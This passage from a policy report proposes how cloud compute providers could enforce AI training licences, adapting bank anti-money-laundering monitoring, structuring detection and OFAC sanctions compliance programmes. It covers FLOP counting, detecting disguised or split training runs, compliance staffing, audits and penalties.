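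Reinforcement learning's share of training computation may also grow with model size. In experiments on small models, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the best share rose from about 20 percent at 50 million parameters to about 28 percent at 680 million. This is weak evidence about the largest models, which are more than a thousand times bigger, but it agrees with the other evidence. A law that counted only pre-training could now miss from a sixth to more than half of the computation.

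Existing laws count computation more broadly. The EU's total includes pre-training, fine-tuning and synthetic data generation, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. If a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, the larger model's computation also counts towards whether the EU's rules for general-purpose models apply, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, but does not mention synthetic data.

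For a compute provider, synthetic data is the hardest part to count, because the developer may generate it elsewhere, as the Olmo team did, or buy it. Reinforcement learning is also hard to count, because chips reach a much smaller share of their peak speed when generating text, so chip-hours greatly overstate the FLOP in this stage. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) counts eight operations per parameter for each piece of text the model generates and then learns from, and only two of the eight are for generation. Yet generation used 87 percent of the energy in the final training stages of the larger Olmo reasoning model, according to Morrison and colleagues. A provider could also easily fail to count the generating chips as part of the run, because they do the same work as a chatbot service.

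Training stages may not remain separate. The single algorithm named in that paper's title merges them, which would make a law that lists stages by name obsolete. It would be safer to count all computation that goes into a model's parameters, including the computation used to generate answers for its own training, whatever the developer calls the stage.

Experiments raise the opposite problem, because the developer is billed for more compute than its final training run used. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. The figures for two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12.3 and 22.6 percent. For Olmo 3, experiments and failed runs took 82 percent of the chip-hours. An account that shows 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP may therefore belong to a developer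 whose largest model used a tenth or a fifth of that.

The account total is still a good reason to ask questions, but it cannot prove that anyone has broken the law. The licence should apply to each model, and each experiment should count as a separate run. Most experiments will be far too small to need a licence, but a developer who calls a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run an experiment would still need one.

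Counting computation by model works badly when a developer adapts a model that someone else trained. Suppose a company has released the parameters of a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP for anyone to download. If that computation counted against everyone who adapted the model, a hospital would need a licence to fine-tune it for an afternoon. If none of it counted, a developer could add a large amount of reinforcement learning and stay far below the threshold. A second, lower threshold for computation added to an already large model would deal with both cases. Some proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's review include a separate limit like this for later training.

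### Does a large contract settle the question?

Cloud companies could object that their market doesn't need anything this elaborate. The largest developers rent chips in blocks worth billions of dollars, after months of negotiation. Signing such a contract is a single event, and the provider can refuse to sign just as a bank can refuse a payment.

By early December 2026, less than three weeks after the remote-access rule took effect, the research firm SemiAnalysis had tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or providers had delayed or cancelled, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The figure combines delays and cancellations, but it suggests that a rule can quickly hold up very large deals.

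The contracts only partly support the objection. In November 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy $38 billion of computing from Amazon over seven years. At $2 per chip-hour, that would pay for about 310,000 chips running continuously. At the speed and utilisation assumed above, they could perform 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about nine days, so the contract could cover more than 270 runs of that size, or none if OpenAI used the chips only to serve ChatGPT. When it signed, Amazon could have checked OpenAI's identity and developer licence, but not the licences for runs that OpenAI had not yet planned.

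Large contracts also grow. OpenAI signed a deal worth up to $11.9 billion with the cloud company CoreWeave in March 2025, then added up to $4 billion in May and up to $6.5 billion in September. Each addition was another occasion to check. A provider that checked only in March would have missed nearly half of the eventual total.

Under a block contract, the developer usually decides which chips work on which job, so the provider also loses the allocation check. The contract could restore this check by requiring the developer to give a licence number before putting more than, say, 5,000 chips on one training job. The provider would then have a specific point at which to check each large run, though it would have to verify that the developer was complying.

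Block contracts are also more typical of the best-known customers than of the market as a whole. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that most of the world's AI compute probably goes to users other than the frontier labs, although the labs' share may become much larger within a few years. A smaller developer may rent 2,000 chips for a month, extend the rental twice, and then ask for 6,000. No single order would look large enough to need a licence, so the provider would have to rely on the running total.

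## Recognising unlicensed training and split runs

A running total shows how much computing a customer has done, but not whether the customer was training a model. Without a way to check for training, an exemption for inference would depend entirely on customers' honesty. Banks have a similar problem, because a drug dealer who is on no sanctions list can open an account, and comparing names will not reveal where the cash comes from. Banks therefore also use transaction monitoring, which means watching an account over time for activity that does not fit the customer.

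### How a bank notices unusual activity

A bank starts with a profile of the activity it expects from a customer. Suppose a bakery tells its bank that it will deposit about $6,000 in cash a week and pay local suppliers. If it then deposits $40,000 a week and wires the money abroad the next day, the bank's software should raise an alert.

The FFIEC examiners' manual describes two types of software. Rule-based systems apply fixed filters, while adaptive ones compare an account with its own past or with similar businesses. Comparing an account with its own past can mislead if its activity was odd from the beginning. The manual gives the example of a check-cashing shop that regularly deposits large sums of cash, although such a shop would normally withdraw cash to pay its customers. Banks also rely on employees who notice something strange and on enquiries from the police.

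An analyst then compares the alert with what the bank knows about the customer. If there is no reasonable explanation, the bank files a suspicious activity report (SAR) with FinCEN, keeps watching the account, and reports again if the activity continues. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, this duty applies to transactions of $5,000 or more when the bank has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime, that the transaction is designed to evade the reporting rules, or that it makes no sense for that customer. The bank must file within 30 days of first noticing the facts, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect, and must telephone the authorities immediately if laundering is still under way.

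The bank may not tell the customer about the report or disclose anything that would reveal it. If the customer's lawyer subpoenas the report, the bank must refuse to hand it over and inform FinCEN. The law also protects the bank from lawsuits over what it reported.

For customers who hide what they are doing, monitoring suits compute better than list screening. Looking up a licence number is quick and exact, but it works only if the customer admits to training a model. A provider also has an easier task than a bank, because it has few large customers to watch and weeks to notice a run.

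Banks' 30-day reporting deadline would be far too long for compute providers, since a training run could pass a licensing threshold well within that time. A provider should report within a day or so. The ban on warning the customer also suits providers poorly. Banks keep quiet so that suspects do not move their money or destroy evidence. A provider can often settle the matter by asking, because an honest customer can produce logs, and pausing the job would reveal the suspicion anyway. The provider should first block outgoing transfers of model files and then ask. The licensing body could still order secrecy when investigators want to find other providers working on the same run.

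### What a provider can see

Heim and colleagues interviewed six compute providers and read the privacy policies of others to find out what data they hold. The table summarises the answers.

| Type of data | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Can a customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Name, billing address, IP addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing | Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
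| Cluster | Power use, network traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, probably by slowing the job down |
| Machine | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some do | Partly, probably by slowing the job down |
| Job | Code, data, training settings | No, by design | Providers normally have nothing to check |

Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 that providers could probably recognise large pre-training runs and large inference services from the billing, cluster and machine data. They expected a pre-training run to use tens of thousands of chips, keep them steadily busy, send data between machines in regular patterns, and exchange little data with the internet. Providers could not tell which data a developer was using or whether the developer had run a particular safety test.

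Heim and colleagues suggested that customers declare what each large job is for. Software would check the declaration against the signals, and staff would follow up unclear cases. The declaration would work much like a bank's profile of a customer's expected activity. But the evidence for the software was thin. Classifiers had reached 95 percent accuracy on ten types of AI job, but researchers had mostly run those jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware. Heim and colleagues warned that even a 5 percent error rate might be too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

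### Experiments with disguised training

Three experiments from 2026 provide better evidence, partly because the researchers tried to fool their own detectors. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already supply, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. They collected these once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models, in machines with up to eight chips each. Their classifier correctly labelled 98.2 percent of 30-second stretches as training or not, and wrongly flagged 3.1 percent of the stretches without training.

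Training is recognisable because it involves more work than inference. After a model has processed a piece of text, working out how to adjust its parameters takes about twice as much computation as processing the text did. A developer can spread that work out but cannot train the model without it.

Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari devised new disguises and then retrained the classifier to recognise them. It averaged 95.2 percent accuracy on unseen types of disguise. When they used knowledge of how the classifier worked to design disguises, it detected only 43 to 87 percent of the unseen ones. It detected at least 99.6 percent when training ran on several chips at once, which matters more for licences because no one can train a very large model on a single chip.

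The 3.1 percent false alarm rate is a bigger problem than it sounds. If the false alarms were spread evenly, the classifier would flag a chip running an honest chatbot about 88 times a day. The result also depends on nobody tampering with the readings. Tampering would be difficult for a customer who rents chips, because the provider controls the machines, but a developer with its own data center could send an inspector false figures. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) explores substitutes for these readings based on how quickly a chip completes set tasks, and presents them as a complement to other checks.

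An inspector could also measure a chip's electricity use from outside. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy, even for language models that were not in its training data.

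They then disguised training in four ways and tested each disguise on a classifier trained on the other three. The classifier caught at least 99 percent of the training under three of the disguises and 48 to 88 percent under the fourth. An extra rule raised detection under the fourth to at least 98 percent. The disguises cut training speed by 28 to 69 percent. A similar slowdown would stretch the 145-day run in the previous section to between 202 and 472 days, and the developer would have to pay for the chips the whole time.

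*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes the method closest to a bank's expected profile. Kimpson recorded an H200's supply current while it did only what its operator had declared, either running inference or sitting idle, and then flagged anything that looked different, so the monitor needed no examples of training. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

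Kimpson's monitor has the same weakness as a bank that judges an account by its past. If the operator trains a model while the inspector records normal activity, the monitor can learn to accept training and give no sign that anything is wrong. Testing it with a known training job exposes some but not all of these failures. A provider could make the recording itself before the customer gets the chips, as long as its own test jobs resemble the customer's closely enough.

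If each chip produced one false alarm every 8.8 hours, a cluster of 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 a day. But a large training run needs most of its chips at the same time, so the provider could ignore isolated alarms and investigate only when hundreds of connected chips triggered alarms together. This ought to work well, though none of the three experiments used more than eight chips at once, and Kimpson's model had only 168 million parameters.

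Training may also become harder to distinguish from inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that detectors depend on the two having distinct signatures, which may not last as their designs converge. Reinforcement learning already mixes the two, because many of the chips in such a run only generate text.

A provider therefore has good reason to question a customer the classifier flags, but little reason to cut that customer off on the flag alone. It should also consider the customer's chip count, which is hard for the customer to falsify. The provider should call a flagged customer with 10,000 chips the same day, but can wait to call one with 50.

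### Customers' secrets and confidential computing

AI developers would object strongly if providers inspected their code and data, which may be worth billions of dollars. Confidential computing keeps the customer's code, data and model weights encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip, so the provider's staff cannot read them even though they control the machine.

This hides the content of a job but not its size. The provider still knows how many chips it supplied and for how long, and can measure their power use and the traffic between machines. It may lose some readings from inside the chip, which is another reason to measure power from outside.

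The same hardware could also help an honest customer. A protected chip can issue a signed statement, called an attestation, of which program it is running. A developer could use one to prove that it ran a required safety test, without showing anyone the model. A chatbot company could prove that its program never changes the model's parameters, which would be stronger evidence for an inference exemption than any power reading. Heim and colleagues thought such proofs needed more development. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, say that Heim and colleagues estimated it would take two to four years to build the technology into chips and servers. Until it is ready, a law could make such proofs optional and offer lighter monitoring to customers who supply them.

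Monitoring can expose secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which attackers used physical signals to recover a model's design and weights. A provider that stores detailed power recordings therefore has to guard them as carefully as the model. The provider may not need such detailed recordings, since Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier lost little accuracy when they cut the number of measurements per second by a factor of 256.

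### From split deposits to split runs

Reports of large cash transactions are among the main ways that American banks comply with the 1970 Bank Secrecy Act, according to the FDIC's *Bank Secrecy Act, Anti-Money Laundering, and Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2025). Banks must report cash transactions over $10,000, so someone with $27,000 could try to avoid a report by depositing $9,000 on each of three days. This is called structuring, and Congress made it a crime in 1986, even when the money is honestly earned.

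Waldemar Ratzlaf paid a gambling debt with bank cheques for just under $10,000 each and was convicted of structuring. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction in 1994 because the jury had not been required to find that he knew structuring was illegal. Later that year, Congress removed the need to prove such knowledge. The law also caught shopkeepers with lawful earnings, and in 2019 Congress restricted the tax authority's power to seize money for structuring alone.

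Banks look for structuring by setting filters below the $10,000 reporting threshold, because a filter that caught only larger transactions would miss it. FFIEC's examples include cash transactions between $7,000 and $10,000, and several of about $3,000 that add up to $30,000 over 15 days.

A developer could similarly spread a training run over several accounts, providers or countries, so that each part looks too small to need a licence. If the threshold applies to the whole model, the developer still needs a licence, but the breach is harder to see. Seferis and Fist argue that providers could detect most split runs by reporting large jobs to a central body. That body would add up each customer's jobs, including those that ran one after another and those that exchanged a lot of data while running at the same time.

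The reporting threshold would have to be well below the licensing threshold. Seferis and Fist suggest 10<sup>24</sup> operations where the legal threshold is 10<sup>26</sup>, so a developer would need more than 100 separate jobs to keep all of them unreported. They also argue that a customer can disguise a training job only by adding activity, such as fake internet traffic, and cannot reduce the computation that training requires.

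This is a theoretical argument, and some of its assumptions are doubtful. Seferis and Fist expect fewer than ten providers to be able to train a leading model, but in Epoch AI's figures, smaller companies and unknown owners hold many advanced chips. Their method adds up jobs by customer, so it would miss a developer that rented chips through several companies unless providers also checked who owned those companies. With chips running at full speed and rented at $2 per chip-hour, 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP costs only about $560,000, so the reports would have to include many ordinary customers. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that the method fails when a model is trained at separate sites that exchange almost no data.

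*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) estimates the cost of training across distant sites. It assumes small sites, most of them within MIRI's limit of 16 H100s, with ordinary internet connections. The hardware would cost about $1.6 million for a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, $31 million for 10<sup>25</sup> and $3.8 billion for 10<sup>26</sup>. At 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, training this way costs about three times as much as training in one place.

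The last tenfold increase in computation multiplies the cost by more than 120, because training becomes less efficient as sites are added. Even then, the resulting model would be only about as good as one trained efficiently in a single data center with 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Scattered small sites are therefore a serious threat to a low ceiling such as MIRI's, but a much smaller threat to a ceiling of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

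These figures have little bearing on a customer who splits a run among three or four large cloud companies. Rahman notes that costs rise much less steeply when the sites are larger. Cloud companies could detect such a customer by combining their records, but finding secret private sites would require other methods. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* proposes tracking chips from the day an agreement begins and protecting whistleblowers, who might include the technicians maintaining the sites.

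A compute law should make it an offence to split a run to avoid a licence, but should require proof of that purpose. Developers also use several providers because chips are scarce or one company is cheaper, and the shopkeepers' experience suggests that people can be harmed when their lawful habits resemble evasion.

### What one provider may tell another

Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* suggests that a government programme for cloud companies to share information could catch training runs split between them. Banks already have something similar in Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act, which lets American financial institutions tell each other about customers they suspect of money laundering or terrorism. Participation is voluntary, but both institutions must register, and the law then protects them from lawsuits over what they share.

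In June 2026 the U.S. Department of the Treasury announced guidance that these exchanges may also cover suspected fraud. Its examples of useful information include several accounts with the same or similar identifying details, which would be an equally good clue to a split training run. McDermott's *FinCEN clarifies the scope of Section 314(b) information sharing includes fraud* (2026) explains that a bank may share information in real time, including about attempted transactions, with a bank that has never dealt with the person. It still must not reveal that it has filed a SAR, except to a bank filing the same report jointly.

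The legal protection is less certain than the guidance implies. American Banker's *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says* quotes Daniel Stipano, a former federal bank regulator, who points out that the statute's protection covers money laundering rather than fraud and that no court has tested it. Congress should therefore write any protection for compute providers into the licensing law itself.

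Cloud companies would also need to consider antitrust law before sharing information. They are a small group of competitors, and knowing who rents how many chips, and at what price, could help them divide up customers or keep prices high. Several of them train their own models and would learn about their rivals' plans. Privacy law also limits sharing, because the names of a customer's owners and administrators are personal data. According to McDermott, banks that use section 314(b) must consider other federal and state privacy laws before sharing information abroad.

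Providers can avoid most of these problems by reporting to the licensing body instead of to each other. Seferis and Fist suggest using customer identifiers in place of legal names. The licensing body would have to issue these, because a customer with a different identifier at each provider would look like several customers. The body could then tell a provider only that the customer's combined total was approaching the threshold, without naming the other companies.

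Direct exchange would still be useful in an emergency, for example when one provider has just refused a customer who is now ordering elsewhere. A narrow version of section 314(b) could allow providers to share suspicions of licence evasion, but not prices or spare capacity.

Section 314(b) is less useful as a model across borders. It covers exchanges with a foreign institution only if that institution is subject to American rules on anti-money-laundering programmes and has registered. If a developer split a run between Virginia and Malaysia, each half could pass as a smaller job that needed no licence unless providers in both countries reported to the same international register.

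## OFAC's five-part compliance programme applied to a compute operator

A provider that looks up licences, investigates owners and watches for split runs needs staff, procedures for them to follow, and a way to find out whether the checks work. Companies that must obey sanctions need the same things, and OFAC has published advice on how to organise them.

### Voluntary, but with a reward

*A Framework for OFAC Compliance Commitments* (OFAC, 2019), released on 2 May, is meant for organisations under American jurisdiction and for foreign ones that do business with Americans or use American goods or services. That includes a foreign data-centre company with American customers.

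The Framework is guidance, and OFAC acknowledges in it that its regulations do not require a formal compliance programme. Cleary Trade Watch's *New OFAC Guidance on Compliance Programs* (2019) points out that OFAC did not prescribe specific controls either. A short commentary, also called *A Framework for OFAC Compliance Commitments*, says that before 2019 companies had to infer OFAC's expectations from its enforcement cases.

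OFAC may reduce a company's penalty if its compliance programme was effective at the time of the violation, and may reduce it further if the programme helped the company correct the problem. OFAC may also consider the programme when deciding whether a case is "egregious", its category for the most serious violations. It has often treated the lack of a programme as a reason for a harsher outcome.

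OFAC can require parts of a compliance programme as a condition of settling a case. It had done so in two settlements by May 2019, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *OFAC Issues Compliance Commitments Framework*. The law firm adds that the five components (management commitment, risk assessment, internal controls, testing and auditing, and training) closely match the anti-money-laundering programmes American banks must already have. A bank can therefore extend an existing programme to cover sanctions, while many compute providers would have to build one.

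### Who can refuse an order

OFAC considers the commitment of senior managers one of the most important factors in a programme's success. They should approve the programme, give it enough money and staff, and appoint a sanctions compliance officer, who in many banks is also the Bank Secrecy Act officer. Compliance staff should report directly to senior management and be able to oversee everyone in the organisation, including senior managers. Employees should be able to report misconduct without fear of reprisal.

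A compute provider could appoint a licence compliance officer with the power to refuse any order and stop any job above the licensing threshold. The officer should report to the chief executive and meet a committee of the board every three months without the chief executive present. Sales staff should earn no commission on a large order until the officer has cleared it.

Nobody in the company could lawfully waive the licence requirement, so the officer should report any attempt to do so to the licensing body within a day. This matters most at a company that trains its own models.

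### Where an unlicensed run could get in

For the risk assessment, OFAC advises a company to review its customers, suppliers, intermediaries, products and locations for ways it might deal with sanctioned people. The company should update the review after any violation. OFAC gives particular attention to mergers and acquisitions, which have caused numerous problems. Banks usually give each new customer a risk rating, which determines how closely they examine that customer later.

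A provider would do better to start with its products. Suppose the threshold is 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and anyone with a credit card can rent up to 64 H100s. A customer running 64 H100s at full speed would need about five years to reach the threshold, while a customer with a reserved cluster of 8,000 would need about two weeks. The provider should therefore assign most of its compliance staff to reserved clusters, resellers and block contracts.

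A provider should recalculate how long its chips would take to reach the threshold whenever it installs faster ones. Nvidia's B200 has about 2.3 times the TPP of an H100, so 64 B200s would reach the threshold in a little over two years. A provider that buys a smaller cloud company should also look up the licences of that company's large customers before completing the purchase, because it will take over any training runs already under way.

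### Controls in the scheduler

OFAC's third component, internal controls, consists of written procedures for identifying, stopping, escalating, reporting and recording forbidden transactions. Companies should be able to adapt quickly to new listings, and should choose and test their software to suit their own risks. If they discover a weakness, they should use a temporary control until they have found and fixed the cause. At a bank, the main controls are the screening software and the reviewers who handle its alerts.

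A provider's main control would be its scheduler, the software that assigns chips to jobs. The scheduler could refuse any job above a set size unless the register showed a valid licence covering it. Engineers sometimes have to override the scheduler, for example during an outage, so an override for a large job should need two people from different teams, one of them in compliance. A mismatch between an order and its licence should reach an analyst within an hour and the compliance officer the same day.

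For each lookup, the provider should record the time, the licence number, the result from the register, the customer, the site, the number of chips, the FLOP used so far and who released the chips. If a test showed that the scheduler ignored expiry dates, staff could check the dates by hand until engineers fixed it.

### Counting dummy orders

OFAC wants auditors to be independent of the work they audit, accountable to senior management, and skilled enough for the job. When they find a fault, the company should act at once. Banks use internal auditors, outside firms or both, though Starling went for years without testing its screening.

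A provider's auditors could place dummy orders through the normal sales process, without warning the staff, and count how many receive chips. They could use expired, withdrawn and borrowed licence numbers, which a regulator could supply, as well as a licence that covers only half the requested computation. Some orders should come through a reseller or as an extension of an existing contract, because a provider may check only new customers. The auditors should also include valid licences to measure how often the provider refuses lawful orders.

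A perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems. If 5 percent of unlicensed orders would get through, there is still about a 1 in 20 chance that the provider will refuse all 60 dummy orders (0.95<sup>60</sup> ≈ 0.046). A useful approximation for tests with no failures, at 95 percent confidence, is:

highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 / number of tests

Ruling out a failure rate above 1 percent therefore takes about 300 test orders. Sales staff at a provider with 40 large customers would notice that many, but the provider could send most of them straight to the scheduler. The formula assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real orders. Software usually gives the same answer to the same order, so auditors learn more from 30 different faults than from 300 copies of one. Repetition is more useful for testing people, who may handle the same order differently from one day to the next.

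### Practising a withdrawal

OFAC recommends training at least once a year, suited to each employee's job, with a test at the end. In a bank, account managers need to recognise evasive answers about ownership, while payment reviewers need to know how to compare a customer with a sanctions list entry.

At a compute provider, sales staff should learn to recognise when one training run has been split across several orders. Engineers need to know which jobs count as training, including reinforcement learning. Night staff should practise blocking outgoing transfers, saving a checkpoint, stopping the chips and then notifying the register when the licensing body withdraws a licence. The compliance officer could hold a drill at three on a Sunday morning and record how long each step took. Employees who fail should not be able to release chips until they pass.

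### Ten causes of past violations

In an annex, OFAC lists ten root causes of the violations it has investigated. Arnold & Porter's *Not as Close to the Vest* (2019) sorts them into inadequate programmes, misunderstood rules, and bad or negligent people. The table shows which of these causes would also apply to a compute provider checking AI training licences.

| Root cause in OFAC's cases | Shared? | What it could look like at a compute provider |
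|---|---|---|
| No formal compliance programme | Yes | Each salesperson decides whether to ask for a licence |
| Misunderstanding the rules | Yes | Staff treat a large reinforcement learning job as inference |
| Helping foreign subsidiaries with forbidden business | Yes | Head office arranges an unlicensed run at a subsidiary abroad |
| Re-exporting American goods to sanctioned customers | Partly | A matter for export controls on chips rather than training licences |
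| Sending forbidden payments through American banks | Hardly | The provider's own payments are a sanctions matter |
| Faulty screening software | Yes | The scheduler uses an old copy of the register |
| Poor checks on customers | Yes | Nobody asks who owns the customer or will receive the weights |
| Scattered compliance staff | Yes | Two regional offices classify the same job differently |
| Unusual payment or business practices | Yes | A customer wants one cluster billed to five companies |
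| Individual employees who break the rules | Yes | A manager enters another customer's licence number |

OFAC's examples of software failures include out-of-date lists and filters that failed to recognise "Habana" as Havana. Poor customer checks have included incomplete enquiries about ownership.

Technology companies still get into trouble over who owns their customers. In October 2026 Extreme Networks agreed to pay about $975,722 because it had sold network hardware and services to a Russian arms maker whose owner was under sanctions, according to Morrison Foerster's *DOJ National Security Division Issues First “Near-Miss” Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2026). Microsoft's Russian sales involved several of the causes in the table.

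Scattered compliance staff may be the hardest problem for a large cloud company to fix, because export lawyers, security engineers and sales managers would each do part of the compliance work. Akin Gump (2019) recommends consistent oversight of compliance staff, a formal process for escalating high-risk customers, and audits of how offices apply the programme. A provider could also let one central team make the final decision on whether a computing job is AI training.

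### A sanctions-style rule for data

The United States has already extended this kind of programme beyond finance. The Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) is a rule meant to keep Americans' personal data from six "countries of concern": China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. It is based partly on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind many American sanctions.

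The rule bans some transactions, such as selling large sets of personal data to a Chinese company. It allows other, "restricted" transactions, such as hiring that company to store the data, only if the American company meets specified security and compliance requirements. The ownership test works like OFAC's 50 Percent Rule, but counts shares held by countries of concern and by "covered persons", meaning foreign companies and people with specified ties to those countries.

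For most data, the rule applies only above a threshold, which for genomic data can be as low as 100 people. *Act before the notice arrives* (Anderson, Lim and Haylamaz, 2026) explains that companies must add up their transactions with the same counterparty over 12 months. This is much like keeping a running total of a customer's FLOP, and it has a similar weakness, because a buyer could stay below the threshold with each of several sellers, although deliberate evasion is illegal.

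The Department of Justice's compliance guide *Data Security Program* (2025) separates legal duties from advice. A company that enters into restricted transactions must have a written compliance programme. It must verify and log what data is involved, who the parties are, who owns them, and how they will receive and use the data. A responsible employee must certify the programme every year, and an independent auditor must examine it. Companies must keep records for ten years and report a banned data sale within 14 days of refusing it.

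The guide recommends training but does not require it. It also says that companies normally need not investigate whether a foreign supplier employs covered persons if the supplier is not one itself. A licensing law could set similar limits, for instance by not expecting providers to investigate every engineer who works for a customer.

Most of the Justice Department's data transfer rule took effect in April 2025, and the audit and due diligence duties followed that October. The department gave companies that were trying to comply a grace period until 8 July. Shortly before it ended, Privacy Daily's *Industry Lacking Clarity Ahead of July 8 Deadline for DOJ Data Rule* (2025) quoted one practitioner as saying, "No one in the world knows what DOJ is expecting." Privacy Daily's *DOJ Expects Full Compliance With Data Transfer Rule by July 8* (2025) reported that a technology trade group had complained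 about a lack of flexibility.

Gibson Dunn's *DOJ Data Security Program Task Force Update* (2025) found that companies were unsure what counted as "access" to data and how closely to investigate suppliers. Many had adopted parts of the required programme even though they had no restricted transactions. Only two S&P 500 companies had mentioned the DOJ rule in an annual report and six in a quarterly one, but most annual reports had come out before the rule took effect.

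The first annual audits and certifications were due by October 2026 (Charfoos, Reed and colleagues, 2026, *The Approaching Audit and Certification Deadlines Under the Bulk Data Transfer Rule*). Companies keep these documents and hand them over only if the Justice Department asks, so outsiders cannot count how many have complied. In October 2025, Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Data Transfer Rule Gives In-House Counsel Few Guideposts* reported that the department had announced no enforcement action. Anderson and colleagues called enforcement "active" in August 2026, but the only cases they named were private lawsuits.

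The rule gives private individuals no right to sue, so the plaintiffs rely on a wiretapping law, arguing that companies intercepted their communications in order to break the data rule. In June 2026 a federal court in Illinois allowed one such case, against Index Exchange, to proceed. The rule shows that a government can impose a bank-style programme on technology companies, but there is little evidence so far of how well they run it.

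### Paperwork

A company can have a complete compliance programme on paper and still break the law. OFAC's tenth root cause covers managers at foreign subsidiaries who dealt with sanctioned customers even though the American parent had a full programme. Some of these managers hid the dealings from compliance staff. Annual certificates may also fail to show whether a programme works. For example, the Justice Department suggests that the responsible employee certify whether compliance staff met the chief executive during the year. An employee could truthfully certify that they had met even if the company had never stopped a forbidden transaction.

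Regulators could reduce this problem by judging compute providers mainly on results. Each provider would report how many dummy orders got through, how many valid orders it refused, and how long it took to stop a training run after its licence was withdrawn. The licensing body would repeat some of the tests itself, changing them often so that providers could not prepare for a known set. This would be harder to do for a bank's money-laundering monitoring, because even an expert may be unsure of the right answer.

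### Fixed rules and judgement

OFAC calls its approach "risk-based", meaning that a company should check most carefully where a violation is most likely or would do most harm. This makes sense for screening names, since a bank cannot investigate every customer who resembles someone on a list. But a developer either has a valid licence or does not. An employee who skipped the licence lookup because a customer had been reliable for years would be granting an exemption that only the licensing body should be able to give.

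Fixed rules can also lead companies to do only what the rules require, and customers may design their orders to fall just within them, as chip designers could with the transistor limits. A licensing law should therefore set fixed rules for checks that have a definite answer and leave the rest to judgement.

| Task | Fixed rule or judgement |
|---|---|
| Looking up the licence before releasing chips | Fixed |
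| Stopping a run when its licence is withdrawn or its FLOP allowance is used up | Fixed |
| Keeping records and reporting refusals | Fixed contents and deadlines |
| Annual audit and dummy orders | Fixed minimum, with more for providers that fail |
| Identifying owners and whoever directs the run | Fixed list of questions, then judgement about the answers |
| Deciding whether several jobs belong to one run | Judgement |
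| Following up a warning from monitoring software | Judgement, with a fixed deadline |
| Number of compliance staff and content of training | Judgement |

Employees could use their judgement to ask more questions or delay an order, but never to replace the lookup. This would also make it easier to excuse a provider that had checked the register in good faith, because the log would prove it. Companies have less certainty under the data rule, because following the Justice Department's suggestions is no defence if something goes wrong, and ignoring them is not in itself a violation.

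### Providers with few staff

A small provider cannot afford a compliance department, an audit team and someone on duty all night. OFAC expects programmes to vary with a company's size, and one person may hold several compliance posts. Under the data rule, a company can reuse an audit it commissioned for another purpose if the audit covers the rule's requirements.

The burden also depends on how many chips the provider has. At $2 per chip-hour, a provider that rents out 500 H100s all year earns about $8.8 million. A full-time compliance officer, at an assumed cost of $200,000, would take 2.3 percent of that. But a single customer would need all 500 chips for nearly eight months to reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, so the provider would seldom have a licence to check, and a manager could do the checks alongside other work. A provider with 5,000 chips could complete such a run in about three weeks,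 but the same officer would take only 0.23 percent of its revenue.

Fixed rules would help small providers most, since an automatic lookup needs no team of analysts and works at night. Providers could share an outside compliance firm for questions that need judgement, or ask the licensing body. They would still need someone who could stop a run at any hour, though this could be the technician already on call for hardware failures.

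## Penalties for screening failures

A compute provider whose staff follow every procedure may still let an unlicensed training run through. Under American sanctions law, a bank that makes the equivalent mistake is strictly liable in civil cases, so OFAC can fine it without proving that anyone there knew about the forbidden payment or was careless. For a criminal conviction, prosecutors have to prove that the violation was wilful. A conviction can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

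OFAC fines only some of the companies it could. It can instead close a case without action, send a cautionary letter, or publish a "finding of violation", which records the breach without a fine. To impose a fine, it first sends a notice proposing a penalty, and the company has 30 days to respond. A company that disputes the final notice must challenge it in federal district court, according to Mr. Sanctions' *Did OFAC Just Change How Sanctions Penalties Work* (2026). Most cases settle before then.

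### How OFAC calculates a fine

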